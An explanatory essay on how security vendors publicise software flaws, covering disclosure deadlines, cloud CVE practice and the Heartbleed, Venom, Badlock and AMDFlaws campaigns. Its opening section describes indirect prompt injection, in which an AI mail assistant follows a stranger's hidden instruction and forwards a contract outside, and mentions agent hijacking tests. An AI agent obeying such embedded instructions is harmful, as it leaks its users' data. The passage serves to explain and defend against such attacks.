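# How commercial security vendors shape public perception of AI agent risk

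## How security flaws become public and who gains from publishing them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and act on a user's behalf, for example by searching a mailbox, opening web pages, running code or sending messages. Like other software, agents have security flaws. The public hears of many of them from security vendors, which are companies that sell products or services meant to protect software, networks or AI systems. A vendor's researchers find a flaw in a product made by another company, referred to here as the platform company, such as Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or Perplexity. They tell the platform company about the flaw and publish an account of it some weeks or months later.

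The vendor chooses which product to examine, often names the flaw, and has a large say in the date and wording of the announcement. It usually also sells something that should help with the flaw. These practices predate AI agents, and the fashion for giving flaws names and logos goes back to Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in widely used encryption software.

The agent flaws that vendors publicise are often cases of indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as an email or web page. Suppose an office worker has an assistant that can read incoming mail, search the company's files and send replies. A stranger sends the worker an email containing an instruction for the assistant to find a recent contract and forward it to an outside address. The model receives both the worker's request and the stranger's email as text and has no fully reliable way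 to tell which to obey, so it may send the contract. If the assistant processes mail on its own, this can happen before the worker has opened anything. Researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs no action from the victim.

### From private report to headline

Suppose a researcher at a security vendor gets this mail assistant to forward a test document. People could disagree about whether this is a vulnerability. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that "allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The guide was written for the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the handling of vulnerability reports since 1988. For a conventional program, the policy is usually clear, such as that strangers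 should not be able to read the server's memory. But an agent's job is to read text and act on it, so a platform company has more room to say that nothing went wrong.

The researcher reports the flaw privately to the platform company, describing its impact and the steps to reproduce it. The report may go through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws and states in advance which flaws qualify. OpenAI's bounty for safety problems, for example, excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its content rules) that produce only rude language, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

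The company's staff then triage the report by checking that the attack works and deciding how serious it is. They often express this as a CVSS score, a standard rating of technical severity from 0 to 10. The score does not measure how likely an attack is, so criminals may never exploit a flaw rated 9.8. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and asks the people who submit them not to publicise anything while it works on a fix.

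Triage can also end with the platform company responding that the behaviour is "by design", meaning that it is intended and therefore not a vulnerability. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes the technical details whenever a company declines to fix something, reasoning that if there is no vulnerability, there is nothing to keep secret. Google Project Zero (2019) says this practice has markedly improved how companies triage its reports.

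If the company accepts the report, its engineers write a fix, and the flaw may get an identifier in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which defenders and their scanners use to track flaws. Many software makers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, assign these identifiers, so a platform company is often the first to decide whether a flaw in its own product enters the list.

The platform company may then publish a short advisory, while the vendor tends to write at greater length, with screenshots and a timeline of the correspondence. The vendor may also turn the finding into a branded vulnerability by giving it a memorable name and often a logo, a website or a press campaign. CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* holds that a brand doesn't make a flaw technically more dangerous. It does draw attention, which can push a company to prioritize that flaw over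 others. CERT/CC answers "Maybe" to the question of whether brands are good or bad for internet security.

By this stage the press has the story. Readers most need to know whether anyone has exploited the flaw in the wild, meaning that attackers have used it against real victims, but the coverage does not always include this. A researcher's demonstration proves only that the attack can work.

### What each party wants

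Vendors put a lot of skilled staff time into finding flaws, then publish the results for free. Their reasons are commercial, though not necessarily cynical. Publishing a flaw in a famous product shows that the vendor's staff can find what the platform company's staff missed, which is hard to show through advertising. It also puts the vendor's name in front of customers and, if the vendor is young, investors. Finally, it creates demand, because a security manager who has just seen a mail assistant leak a contract is more likely to take a call from a firm that sells filters for mail assistants.

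A small industry of marketers serves this need. CyberEdge Group's *Media Kit* offers security companies original research, lead generation (collecting the contact details of likely buyers) and visibility in the security press. Green Flag Digital, a marketing agency, presents the vendor CrowdStrike's annual threat report as a model for such material and discusses whether to make readers fill in a form to see it. These firms are selling their own services, so their pages are evidence of what vendors can buy but not of how any particular disclosure came about.

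Some people in the security industry dislike the use of flaws for marketing. Cris Thomas of X-Force Red, IBM's security testing team, told Axios that naming flaws "reeks of marketing, salesmanship and pop culture". Help Net Security's opinion piece *Why vulnerability disclosure shouldn't be a marketing tool* urged vendors not to build campaigns around new flaws, partly because scares give politicians arguments for restricting security research. But names also have a practical use. Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* (2019) pointed out that people can discuss a bug called "I am root" without worrying that they have mixed up CVE-2019-0123 and CVE-2019-0132.

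The platform company wants time, quiet and a low severity rating. Time lets engineers test the fix, and a low rating means fewer alarmed customers. Some of this also serves users, because announcing a problem without offering a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one exists, as Householder and colleagues warn. In CERT/CC's experience, legal threats meant to keep a flaw quiet tend to amplify the discussion and discourage researchers from reporting privately next time. The extra attention also leads others to look for more flaws in the same products, and CERT/CC advises companies not to underestimate spite as a motive.

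Individual researchers want credit, permission to talk about their work, and perhaps money. A CVE and a high severity score help their careers. Platform companies can give researchers some of these things without publicizing the flaw. The 2026 case known as Comment and Control, for example, led to three paid reports and no public advisories.

Journalists need new stories that general readers can follow, preferably about companies those readers have heard of. A vendor's announcement provides all of this and an expert to quote, and few newsrooms can reproduce the attack themselves. The trade press also has a financial tie to the industry it covers. ISMG, a publisher of security news, uses its *Brand Awareness* page to sell advertisers "Demand Generation, Thought Leadership, and Brand Awareness". That does not show that advertisers influence its coverage, but the companies in the news are often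 the same kind as those buying the advertisements. CERT/CC observes that media attention is often out of proportion to a flaw's severity, which it attributes in some cases to clever marketing and in others to a run of similar stories in the recent news.

### Disclosure deadlines

How long a platform company can keep a flaw quiet depends largely on which disclosure rules the finder follows, and security researchers have argued over those rules for decades. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once. Users learn of the danger as early as attackers do, and the company has a strong reason to fix the flaw quickly, but attackers have the details before a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. People often call this responsible disclosure, a name that implies full disclosure is irresponsible.

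If researchers wait for a company to fix a flaw before publishing it, the fix may never come. Google's researchers let companies set the publication date for more than a decade, and Google Project Zero recalls that many fixes took over six months and some reported flaws were never fixed. The team therefore adopted a 90-day deadline, after which it published the details whether or not a patch existed, with a short grace period for companies about to release one. By 29 July 2025 it had counted 2,131 flaws under this rule and published 95 of them without a patch. One company was responding 40% faster than it had seven years earlier. These are the team's own figures, and they cannot show how the same companies would have behaved without a deadline.

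Economists have tried to measure that difference. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They found that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. A journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, followed in 2010. These estimates are for publication itself, which puts a related but different pressure on companies than a deadline that threatens publication.

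The result is also less reliable than a single number suggests. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the group's data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and found that in the raw figures companies took longer to patch public flaws than private ones. A likely explanation is that finders reported the worst flaws privately and companies fixed the worst flaws first. After adjustment for severity and other factors, private flaws took about 35% longer to patch. The gap was around 90% for low-severity flaws but only 13% for high-severity ones, and the model fitted the data poorly. If the pattern is real, publicity mainly speeds up repairs that companies would otherwise have put off.

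Vumetric's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* (2020) reports an analysis of 473 exploited flaws, in which releasing attack code before a patch did not create a sense of urgency among companies.

Project Zero has changed its disclosure rule several times. From 2021 it held back the details for a further 30 days after a timely fix, so that users could install it. In July 2025 the team added an early notice, which Willis (2025) explained as a way to alert the many manufacturers that use other companies' components in their products and are slow to pass on fixes. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team now names the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but withholds all technical detail. One entry on Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page records a report to Apple on 30 October 2026 about "macOS Frameworks", with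 a deadline of 28 January 2027. Such a notice is much plainer than the publicity for a branded vulnerability, but it still puts a company's name next to an unfixed flaw. Willis conceded that for some companies it might create "unwelcome noise and attention". The security writer Bruce Schneier said he had "mixed feelings" in Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025).

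Project Zero made a larger change in November 2026 because of AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would drop the extra 30 days and publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team is shortening the deadline gradually because platform companies objected that a harsh one would make them fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, or that some of them would give up trying to meet it.

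Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. For flaws that Anthropic reports to others from January 2027, it shortens the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest, because when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The problem had already arisen with a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, its finder negotiated five days of secrecy, but within hours other people had independently discovered and published the same class of flaw, before any Linux distribution had a patch ready.

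Google and Anthropic also have interests here. Google competes with many of the companies it reports to, and Anthropic's announcement directs software maintainers to a free scanning service that runs on its own models. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is gentler on the companies that receive its reports. OpenAI does not commit to a strict timeline and usually waits for their consent before publishing, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks or a company that fails to act.

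### When there is nothing to install

Disclosure deadlines developed for installed software, where the company writes a patch, millions of people have to install it, and publication prompts them to do so. A hosted AI service runs on the company's own servers, where one change can protect every user at once. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, it combined conventional flaws with an agent hijacking attack and got past the product's defences about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Agents that run on a user's own machine, such as coding tools and browsers, may still need an update.

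For years, cloud companies did not disclose flaws in their services because they could fix them quickly. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) said that the company assigned CVEs to cloud flaws when customers or the industry had to act. The silence annoyed the people who found the flaws. Data Center Knowledge reported that Amit Yoran, then head of the security vendor Tenable, accused Microsoft of "silently" patching a flaw that Tenable had reported in its Azure cloud and of "downplaying the risk". Microsoft had a cloud service to protect, and Tenable sells tools for finding and managing vulnerabilities, so neither was neutral about how serious the flaw was.

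Microsoft has since committed, in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), to issuing CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers do not need to take any action. In 2025 it published several for Azure flaws that its own testers had found and it had already fixed, according to The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's policy is closer to the older custom. It generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes but not to those on its servers, and it excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour.

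Outsiders can check very little of this. Because Linux developers work in the open, Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues (*The Sound of Silence*, 2020) could spot secretly prepared fixes for 12 flaws in the public code between 2 and 179 days before official disclosure. A hosted agent has no public record of code changes, and Silvanovich notes that even Project Zero has trouble establishing whether a company has fixed code that it never releases to the public.

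When a vendor finds a flaw in a hosted agent, its blog post may be the only detailed public record, and it often describes an attack that no longer works. Customers may still want to know whether an attacker could have read their files before the fix, and the makers of other agents can look for the same weakness in their own products. But few readers will have a patch to install, and the reported severity will often be the vendor's own estimate.

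## Heartbleed, 2014: the first flaw with a logo

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Unlike the operator of a hosted service, the OpenSSL team depended on the people running each website to install the fix, so those people had to hear about it quickly. The Finnish security vendor Codenomicon, one of the flaw's two discoverers, gave it a name, a logo of a bleeding heart and a website. In *Exploiting the Exploit*, the industry analyst Hoffenberg (2014) knew of no earlier computer bug with both its own website and logo.

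Heartbleed came from a simple mistake in how OpenSSL handled Heartbeat, a feature that lets one computer check that another is still there on an encrypted connection. The first computer sends a short piece of data and a number stating its length, and the second sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not check the number. If an attacker sent a few bytes but stated a length of 64,000, the server returned those bytes plus whatever was next to them in its memory, which could include passwords, private messages or the private key on which the server's encryption depends. The fix was to discard any message whose stated length exceeds its real length. The faulty code had been in released versions since March 2012. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues pointed out later in 2014, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, that ordinary websites had little need for the feature.

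Bruce Schneier called the flaw "catastrophic" and rated it 11 on a scale of 1 to 10. Fiscutean quoted him ten years later in the retrospective *Heartbleed*. Codenomicon probably overestimated the flaw's reach. The company suggested that 66% of sites with encrypted connections were vulnerable, but that figure was the combined market share of two popular web server programs. Durumeric and colleagues put the share among the million most popular sites at between 24% and 55%, since some operators had older versions of OpenSSL or did not use the affected feature. The higher figure still reached the public through the Los Angeles Times' *How and why the ‘Heartbleed’ bug got its name*, which described OpenSSL as "used by 66% of Internet servers".

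### Who knew, and when

Durumeric and colleagues pieced together the order of events:

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Neel Mehta of Google finds the flaw, and Google fixes its own servers |
| 31 March | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other websites, gets private notice and fixes its servers |
| 1 April | Google tells the OpenSSL team |
| 2 April | Codenomicon finds the flaw independently |
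| 3 April | Codenomicon tells Finland's National Cyber Security Centre |
| 4 April | Akamai, another carrier of web traffic, gets private notice and fixes its servers |
| 5 April | Codenomicon buys the address heartbleed.com |
| 6 April | The OpenSSL team warns several distributors of Linux |
| 7 April | The Finnish centre tells the OpenSSL team, which publishes the fix and an advisory; Cloudflare and Codenomicon announce the flaw on Twitter |

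OpenSSL had no full-time developers. The team had six days' notice from Google but only a couple of hours from the Finnish side. When the team learned that two groups had found the flaw independently, it released the fix the same day, presumably because an attacker now seemed more likely to find it too.

Ossi Herrala, a Codenomicon developer, came up with the name on Saturday 5 April. Somebody at the company registered the web address the same day, two days before the public advisory. Solar Designer (2014) posted the registration record to a mailing list for security specialists in the thread *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*. In the same discussion, the researcher Michal Zalewski found it "somewhat perplexing" that Codenomicon had time to register a "vanity domain" two days before the OpenSSL team heard from the Finnish centre.

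Codenomicon's defence was that it had already reported the flaw. Ari Takanen, its chief research officer, told eWEEK that his team contacted the Finnish centre within hours of the discovery. He said Codenomicon wrote its questions and answers for the companies it expected to warn, and posted them for the public when others announced the flaw sooner than expected. The dates support his claim about reporting the flaw, since the company went to the centre before it bought the address. The dates do not show why it left the centre to contact OpenSSL instead of writing to the team itself. Takanen's account also does not fit easily with that of David Chartier, then Codenomicon's chief executive. According to the Los Angeles Times, Chartier said that while the staff were still working out how to patch the hole, they were also thinking about how to get the news beyond security insiders.

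Advance notice was uneven. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook knew early. Red Hat, Debian and three other operating system distributors had less than a day, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had no warning. A scan 22 hours after the announcement found 630 vulnerable sites among the 10,000 most popular, including Yahoo, Flickr and Stack Overflow. Durumeric and colleagues concluded that the hasty and poorly coordinated disclosure had delayed repairs.

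John Edgar of DigitalOcean, a cloud company that had to patch in a hurry, told eWEEK that Codenomicon had treated Heartbleed "as a marketing and PR play in the name of security". His anger was understandable, but Codenomicon was not responsible for much of the unfairness. Cloudflare had patched two days before Codenomicon found the flaw, so someone else must have tipped it off. Google's handling of the flaw was arguably more consequential than Codenomicon's marketing, though it had no logo to remind people of it. Google had waited 11 days before telling the people who could fix the software. In the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*, Willy Susilo of the University of Wollongong called the company "very selfish in this particular instance".

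### How many people heard of it

The OpenSSL advisory did not use the name Heartbleed. eWEEK's reporter at first called it the Heartbeat SSL flaw, and recalled in *Heartbleed a Year Later* that by the middle of the next day editors were asking whether that name was a mistake, because other publications were saying Heartbleed. G5 Cyber Security's *The Marketing of Heartbleed* cites figures from Chartier that Codenomicon's site had nearly 4.3 million visits from just over 3 million visitors. It also reports nearly 700,000 tweets about Heartbleed in less than two weeks.

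Pew Research Center's *Heartbleed's Impact* (2014) provides better evidence of public awareness. Pew surveyed a national sample of 1,501 American adults by landline and mobile phone, in English and Spanish, between 23 and 27 April. Of all the adults surveyed, 60% had heard of the bug, 19% "a lot" and 41% "a little", with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among internet users, 39% said they had taken steps to protect themselves, such as changing a password or cancelling an account. They made up 61% of the internet users who had heard of Heartbleed.

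These figures are high for a programming error, but Heartbleed was still a middling news story. In the same survey, 46% of adults had heard a lot about the tensions between Russia and Ukraine. Pew compared public awareness of Heartbleed to awareness of the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme a few months earlier. Awareness of Heartbleed was also concentrated among people with more education and money, and 77% of those with a college education had heard of the bug.

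The survey cannot show how much of this was due to the name, because Pew did not ask about a comparable flaw without one. The protective steps are also self-reported. Changing a password helped only if the website had already installed the fix, so experts advised people to check that first. Six percent of internet users believed that somebody had stolen their information through Heartbleed, though few of them could have known whether this was true.

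Attackers used the flaw, at least after its publication. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from three research networks and a decoy server and found no attempt to exploit it before 7 April, although their records did not cover the whole two years. The first attempt came about 21 and a half hours after the announcement. They counted 5,948 attempts, but roughly two-thirds came from one public service for testing whether a site was vulnerable. Canada's tax agency had to shut its online filing service after a breach that exploited the flaw, and police arrested a 19-year-old student, as Silicon UK's *Heartbleed a Year Later* recounts. Thieves also used the flaw to take about $6,500 in bitcoin from 12 customers of a lending site, which later reimbursed them.

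The publicity for Heartbleed was roughly proportionate to the danger. Axios, which is otherwise sceptical of branded flaws, said that if any vulnerability deserved a marketing campaign, it was Heartbleed.

### Whether the name sped up the repair

Chartier claimed that the name did more than inform people. He credited the memorable name and "cute" logo for organisations' swift response, in a Guardian interview reported in CMO's *Marketing experts highlight brand lessons in Heartbleed security flaw*. Two days after the advisory, Patrick McKenzie made much the same argument in Kalzumeus' *What Heartbleed Can Teach the OSS Community About Marketing* (2014). He pointed out that nobody remembered CVE-2013-0156, whereas word of Heartbleed had spread within a day and got hundreds of thousands of people to act.

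Durumeric and colleagues, who scanned the internet repeatedly from 9 April, found that all of the 100 most popular sites had installed the fix within 48 hours. Among the million most popular, the share of encrypted sites that were still vulnerable fell from 11.5% on 9 April to 3.1% on 4 June. Most of that drop came in the first two weeks, after which progress nearly stopped. Ten years later, Chartier told Fiscutean that around 60,000 servers were still running a vulnerable version.

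The group compared this response with the response to a 2008 flaw that had no such campaign, to judge whether it was unusually fast. Debian's version of OpenSSL had been generating keys from a set so small that an attacker could list them all. Operators fixed Heartbleed somewhat faster than the Debian flaw. The group thought publicity had probably helped but called the exact causes "difficult to determine".

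The comparison is also difficult because fixing the Debian flaw took more work. Affected operators had to create new keys and obtain new certificates, the digital documents used to verify a site's identity. For Heartbleed, the researchers counted a server as fixed once it had the software update. They found that operators replaced certificates more slowly after Heartbleed than in 2008.

Heartbleed might have exposed a site's private keys, so a careful repair included replacing them. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% installed the update within a month, but only about 10% replaced their certificates, and 14% of those kept the same private key and so gained nothing. A year after the disclosure, Fortune (2015) reported a survey by Venafi, a vendor of tools for managing keys and certificates. Venafi scanned more than 600,000 machines belonging to the world's 2,000 largest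 companies and found that only 15% had completed all three recommended steps. Venafi had an interest in that result, but it agrees with the academic scans. The same name and logo covered every part of the repair, but most operators only installed the update.

IBM's research group, X-Force, took a less favourable view of branding. According to a summary in Security Intelligence, IBM's security publication, 59% of banking apps were still unpatched three months after the disclosure of an unbranded flaw in Apache Cordova, a toolkit for building mobile apps. Just over half of the servers affected by Heartbleed had been patched after two months. IBM considered the difference slight and concluded that knowing the name had not increased patching.

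That conclusion goes too far. The first figure concerns apps, which developers have to rebuild with the corrected toolkit, and the second concerns servers, which administrators update. Taken at face value, the figures even suggest that Heartbleed was repaired slightly faster, with more than half fixed in two months against 41% in three. IBM's figure for Heartbleed is also well below what Durumeric and colleagues measured, so the two groups were probably not counting the same machines.

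Neither comparison isolates the effect of the name, because Heartbleed differed from the other flaws in many other ways. It was easy to exploit, it affected sites that nearly everyone used, and a fix was available on the day of the announcement. Reporters would have covered a security hole at Google and Yahoo under any name. Codenomicon's site also gave plain instructions, which might have worked as well without the bleeding-heart logo. Nobody has run a proper test, which would need two similar flaws, only one of them with a name.

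The best causal evidence from the episode comes from an experiment with plain notification emails. Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues randomly divided the contact addresses for machines that were still vulnerable into two groups. They emailed the first group a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a repair guide, and made the second group wait. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of the second, a 47% increase. All seventeen recipients who answered a short survey had already known about Heartbleed, but typically they had missed some machines or did not control them directly. They knew from the publicity that the flaw existed, but they still needed to learn which of their machines had it. The researchers wondered whether the emails would have worked so well for a less famous bug.

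Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security vendor Veracode, told Axios that companies without a mature process for ranking repairs fix branded flaws first so that they can answer customers who ask about them. If he is right, Chartier's claim is plausible for a flaw as serious as Heartbleed, but the same habit would also lead these companies to prioritize a trivial flaw with a good logo.

### What people found next in OpenSSL

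The attention also brought OpenSSL more money and developers, an effect that is easier to document. Before Heartbleed, the project received about $2,000 a year in donations, although much of the web depended on it. Nearly 1,500 reported problems were waiting for an answer. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020), the Linux Foundation afterwards set up a fund for neglected but important software and paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, while donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to 15 members.

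People reported an average of 4 vulnerabilities a year before Heartbleed and about 30 a year from 2014 to 2016, for a total of 91 in those three years. Only 5 of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed. The rest were in older code, and people found them because they had started to look. From 2017 to 2019 the rate fell to about 7 a year, and the average severity also declined. Walden notes that the rate was also 7 a year in the four years just before Heartbleed, so the long-run average of 4 makes the jump look a little steeper than it was.

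It is hard to say how much of this search the publicity caused, because Walden studied a single project and tools for finding bugs were improving over the same years. All 16 reports that gave a method of discovery cited fuzzing, in which a program sends large amounts of malformed input to the software under test, and nine credited a fuzzing service run by Google. But the Linux Foundation's fund was a direct response to Heartbleed, and the money probably would not have arrived without the headlines. This fits CERT/CC's observation that attention to one flaw leads people to look for others. Walden also warns that a project with few known vulnerabilities may simply be one that nobody has examined closely.

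### What Codenomicon gained

Codenomicon sold fuzzing tools, and its engineers found Heartbleed while improving one of them, Defensics, so the discovery demonstrated what the company sold. Hope Frank, its chief marketing officer, told eWEEK that "our intent was never to market", but to inform and advise. Chartier acknowledged, however, that Heartbleed had "helped get our name out" and helped people understand what the company did. Mehta had found the bug first, but Codenomicon's name and artwork spread around the world. In the summer of 2014 Codenomicon and Mehta each received a Pwnie, an award from the security community, for the best server-side bug.

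Edgar had predicted that the campaign would encourage imitators, and within a year eWEEK described it as a model that other vendors had tried to copy. When a serious flaw in the Unix Bash shell appeared later in 2014, researcher Davi Ottenheimer joked on Twitter that it was "not big until there's a logo", and another researcher promptly supplied one, along with the name Shellshock. On April Fool's Day 2015, Brian Gorenc of the vendor Trend Micro offered people who found bugs two hours of graphic design work for their bugs. Some later campaigns, such as those for Venom, Badlock and AMDFlaws, used the same method for flaws that deserved it less.

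A year after the disclosure, Codenomicon also found a buyer, as Aim Security would after publicising a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot in 2025. Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software that was expanding into security testing, announced the purchase on 20 April and completed it on 29 June (Synopsys, 2015). Synopsys described the deal as not material to its finances, and the companies did not disclose the price, so Heartbleed's effect on it cannot be calculated. Codenomicon also had established products and customers in telecommunications, finance and government, any of which could have attracted a buyer. But Synopsys clearly valued the association with Heartbleed. Its April announcement credited Defensics with the discovery and a Codenomicon engineer with the name, and its much shorter notice in June still introduced Codenomicon as the company known for finding the flaw.

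## Venom, Badlock and AMDFlaws: publicity that ran ahead of severity

Heartbleed deserved most of the attention it received. Over the next four years, other vendors gave similar publicity to flaws that were harder to exploit. Venom, Badlock and AMDFlaws were all real, but early accounts made them sound more dangerous than they were.

### Venom, 2015

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical machine. Software called a hypervisor keeps them apart so that customers cannot reach each other's data. In 2015 Jason Geffner, a researcher at the American security vendor CrowdStrike, found a flaw that might let a customer break out of a virtual machine. The flaw dated from 2004 and was in the code that simulates a floppy disk drive in QEMU, an open-source program that several popular hypervisors draw on. CrowdStrike named it Venom, short for "virtualized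 environment neglected operations manipulation", and gave it a web page and a cobra logo.

Geffner (2015) confirmed in *RE*, an email to a public security mailing list, that he had sent the technical details to a private list for operating system distributors on 30 April. CrowdStrike announced the flaw on 13 May. Those 13 days were far fewer than Project Zero's 90, but they were enough for the main repairs. Network Computing's *Experts' Opinions Mixed On VENOM Vulnerability* reported that some cloud providers had patched their systems before the announcement and that other companies released patches the same day. CrowdStrike notified the affected companies more evenly about Venom than Google and Codenomicon had about Heartbleed.

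ZDNet called Venom "Bigger than Heartbleed", and Fortune's headline described it as shattering cloud security. The Wall Street Journal reported that companies were "scrambling" to respond, but wrote a day later that anyone who blinked might have missed it. The Christian Science Monitor's *What the security industry can learn from the World Health Organization* noted that the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave Venom a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, just inside the high-risk band. The database had already listed nearly 800 high-risk flaws that year, few of which had been promoted with a logo and a public relations team.

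Wanner (2015) wrote that there was "no reason to panic" in *VENOM*, a post for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks. An attacker first needed administrator access inside a virtual machine, and nobody had demonstrated the worst case, in which the attacker reaches other customers' machines. Attack code appeared on the afternoon of the announcement, but Network Computing knew of no real-world attacks.

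An attacker needed administrator access to a virtual machine, which people who rent one normally have. CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability* (2015) also pointed out that some security products open suspicious files inside a virtual machine to see what they do, often with administrator rights, so an attacker might only have to send such a product a malicious file. When a reader raised this with Wanner, he called it a "cool attack vector" but did not think it worth worrying about. The better reason not to worry was that a cloud provider could protect all its customers by patching its own hypervisors, whereas fixing Heartbleed had depended on the operators of hundreds of thousands of separate servers.

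In 2014, Amazon, Rackspace and IBM had to restart machines across their clouds to fix a flaw in the Xen hypervisor, CVE-2014-7188. Kerner (2015), in *The Venomous Search for the Next Heartbleed, and VENOM Isn’t It*, judged that flaw far worse than Venom, but no vendor had branded it and it received much less coverage.

Some of the doubts about Venom came from CrowdStrike's choice of what to publish. The mailing list's moderator, Solar Designer, told Geffner that one paragraph of his notice was "purely PR" and complained that the Venom website let visitors download the graphics but not the four-page technical description that CrowdStrike had circulated privately. He wrote that he appreciated the discovery and how CrowdStrike had handled it, but that people were now asking whether the flaw was exploitable "or just hype". CrowdStrike said it was withholding details because some products were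 still vulnerable. But Geffner's reply directed readers to a post by the Linux company Red Hat that described the faulty code and the commands an attacker could use. Withholding the details therefore did little to hinder attackers, and it left reporters who could not follow Red Hat's post with few facts beyond the name by which to judge the flaw.

CrowdStrike sells software that detects intruders, and the publicity around Venom promoted the skill of the company's researchers more than any remedy for the flaw. CrowdStrike presented Venom so much like Heartbleed that reporters were likely to compare the two, though the company did not write the "bigger than Heartbleed" headlines.

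### Badlock, 2016

Badlock had a name, a logo and a website before the public knew what it was. On 23 March 2016 the German IT services company SerNet announced a crucial security bug in Windows and in Samba, free software that lets other operating systems share files with Windows computers. SerNet promised details and patches for 12 April, 20 days later.

Stefan Metzmacher, a SerNet employee and core Samba team member, had found the flaw. The affected developers had plenty of private notice. According to Red Hat's *How Badlock was discovered and fixed*, going through all of Samba's code took almost ten months, and Metzmacher found several related weaknesses on the way. Microsoft and the Samba team also agreed to the release date, and the dispute was over the public announcement.

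SerNet argued that administrators needed time to prepare because attackers would work out the flaw from the patches "in no time". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *German Security Firm Fires Starting Pistol on Badlock Bug*, the company's co-founder, Johannes Loxen, wrote on Twitter that marketing for the company was "a side effect of course", then later deleted the message. The announcement on SerNet's site also mentioned SAMBA+, the company's own Samba offering.

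The warning seems to have been of little use to administrators. They did not know which versions or settings the flaw affected, and they would have expected to install updates on 12 April anyway, because it was Microsoft's regular monthly patch day. The warning may have been more useful to attackers. In *Bad Luck Over The Upcoming Badlock Vulnerability?*, Jericho (2016) wrote that announcing a flaw this way taunts people into looking for it, and already guessed from the two product names that the fault was in a protocol the products shared. In a second post, *Badlock* (2016), Jericho rejected the usual defence of publicity, that it pushes companies to fix things, because the patches were already on their way. SerNet could have revealed the name along with the patches and received nearly as much credit.

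Computers on a network can sign their messages, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, or encrypt them. The flaw turned out to let an attacker who could interfere with a connection make both sides drop these protections. It deserved a patch, but the attacker first had to get between the two machines, whereas Heartbleed worked against any vulnerable server from anywhere on the internet. The Register's *Bug hype haters gonna hate hate hate* (2016) called Badlock "more like Sadlock", and somebody set up a mocking website at sadlock.org. SerNet's prediction of immediate exploits does not seem to have come true, as there is no well-known case of criminals using the flaw.

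Grooten (2016), in *It's fine for vulnerabilities to have names*, thought that SerNet deserved credit for discovering Badlock but that its marketing had backfired. Naked Security, a publication of the security vendor Sophos, asked in *Heartbleed, ImageTragick, Badlock* whether the public had reached "glamour vulnerability fatigue".

### AMDFlaws, 2018

CTS Labs was a small and very new Israeli company. PC Gamer's *AMD's supposed chip security flaws are being called into question* found that it had registered its web address in June 2017 and appeared to have four people. On 13 March 2018 it announced 13 flaws in AMD processors and their supporting chips, after giving AMD only 24 hours' notice. Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018) pointed out that CTS Labs had registered amdflaws.com at least three weeks before the announcement, and that the site offered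 video interviews, charts and images for the media to use.

In an unusual disclaimer in the report, CTS Labs stated that it might have, "either directly or indirectly, an economic interest" in the share prices of the companies it wrote about. Motherboard reported that about half an hour after publication, the financial firm Viceroy Research released what it called an obituary for AMD. Viceroy had a record of promoting short selling, in which investors borrow shares and sell them, then profit if they can buy them back at a lower price. Viceroy declared AMD's shares worth "$0.00" and predicted that the company would have to file for bankruptcy.

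Nobody could have written that report from scratch in half an hour. SearchSecurity reported that CTS Labs had shown its findings to other researchers a week earlier and that someone had leaked them to Viceroy. CTS Labs told Motherboard that it did not discuss its research clients. The disclaimer and the leak are good reasons for suspicion, but they do not prove that CTS Labs itself bet against AMD or show who paid for the work.

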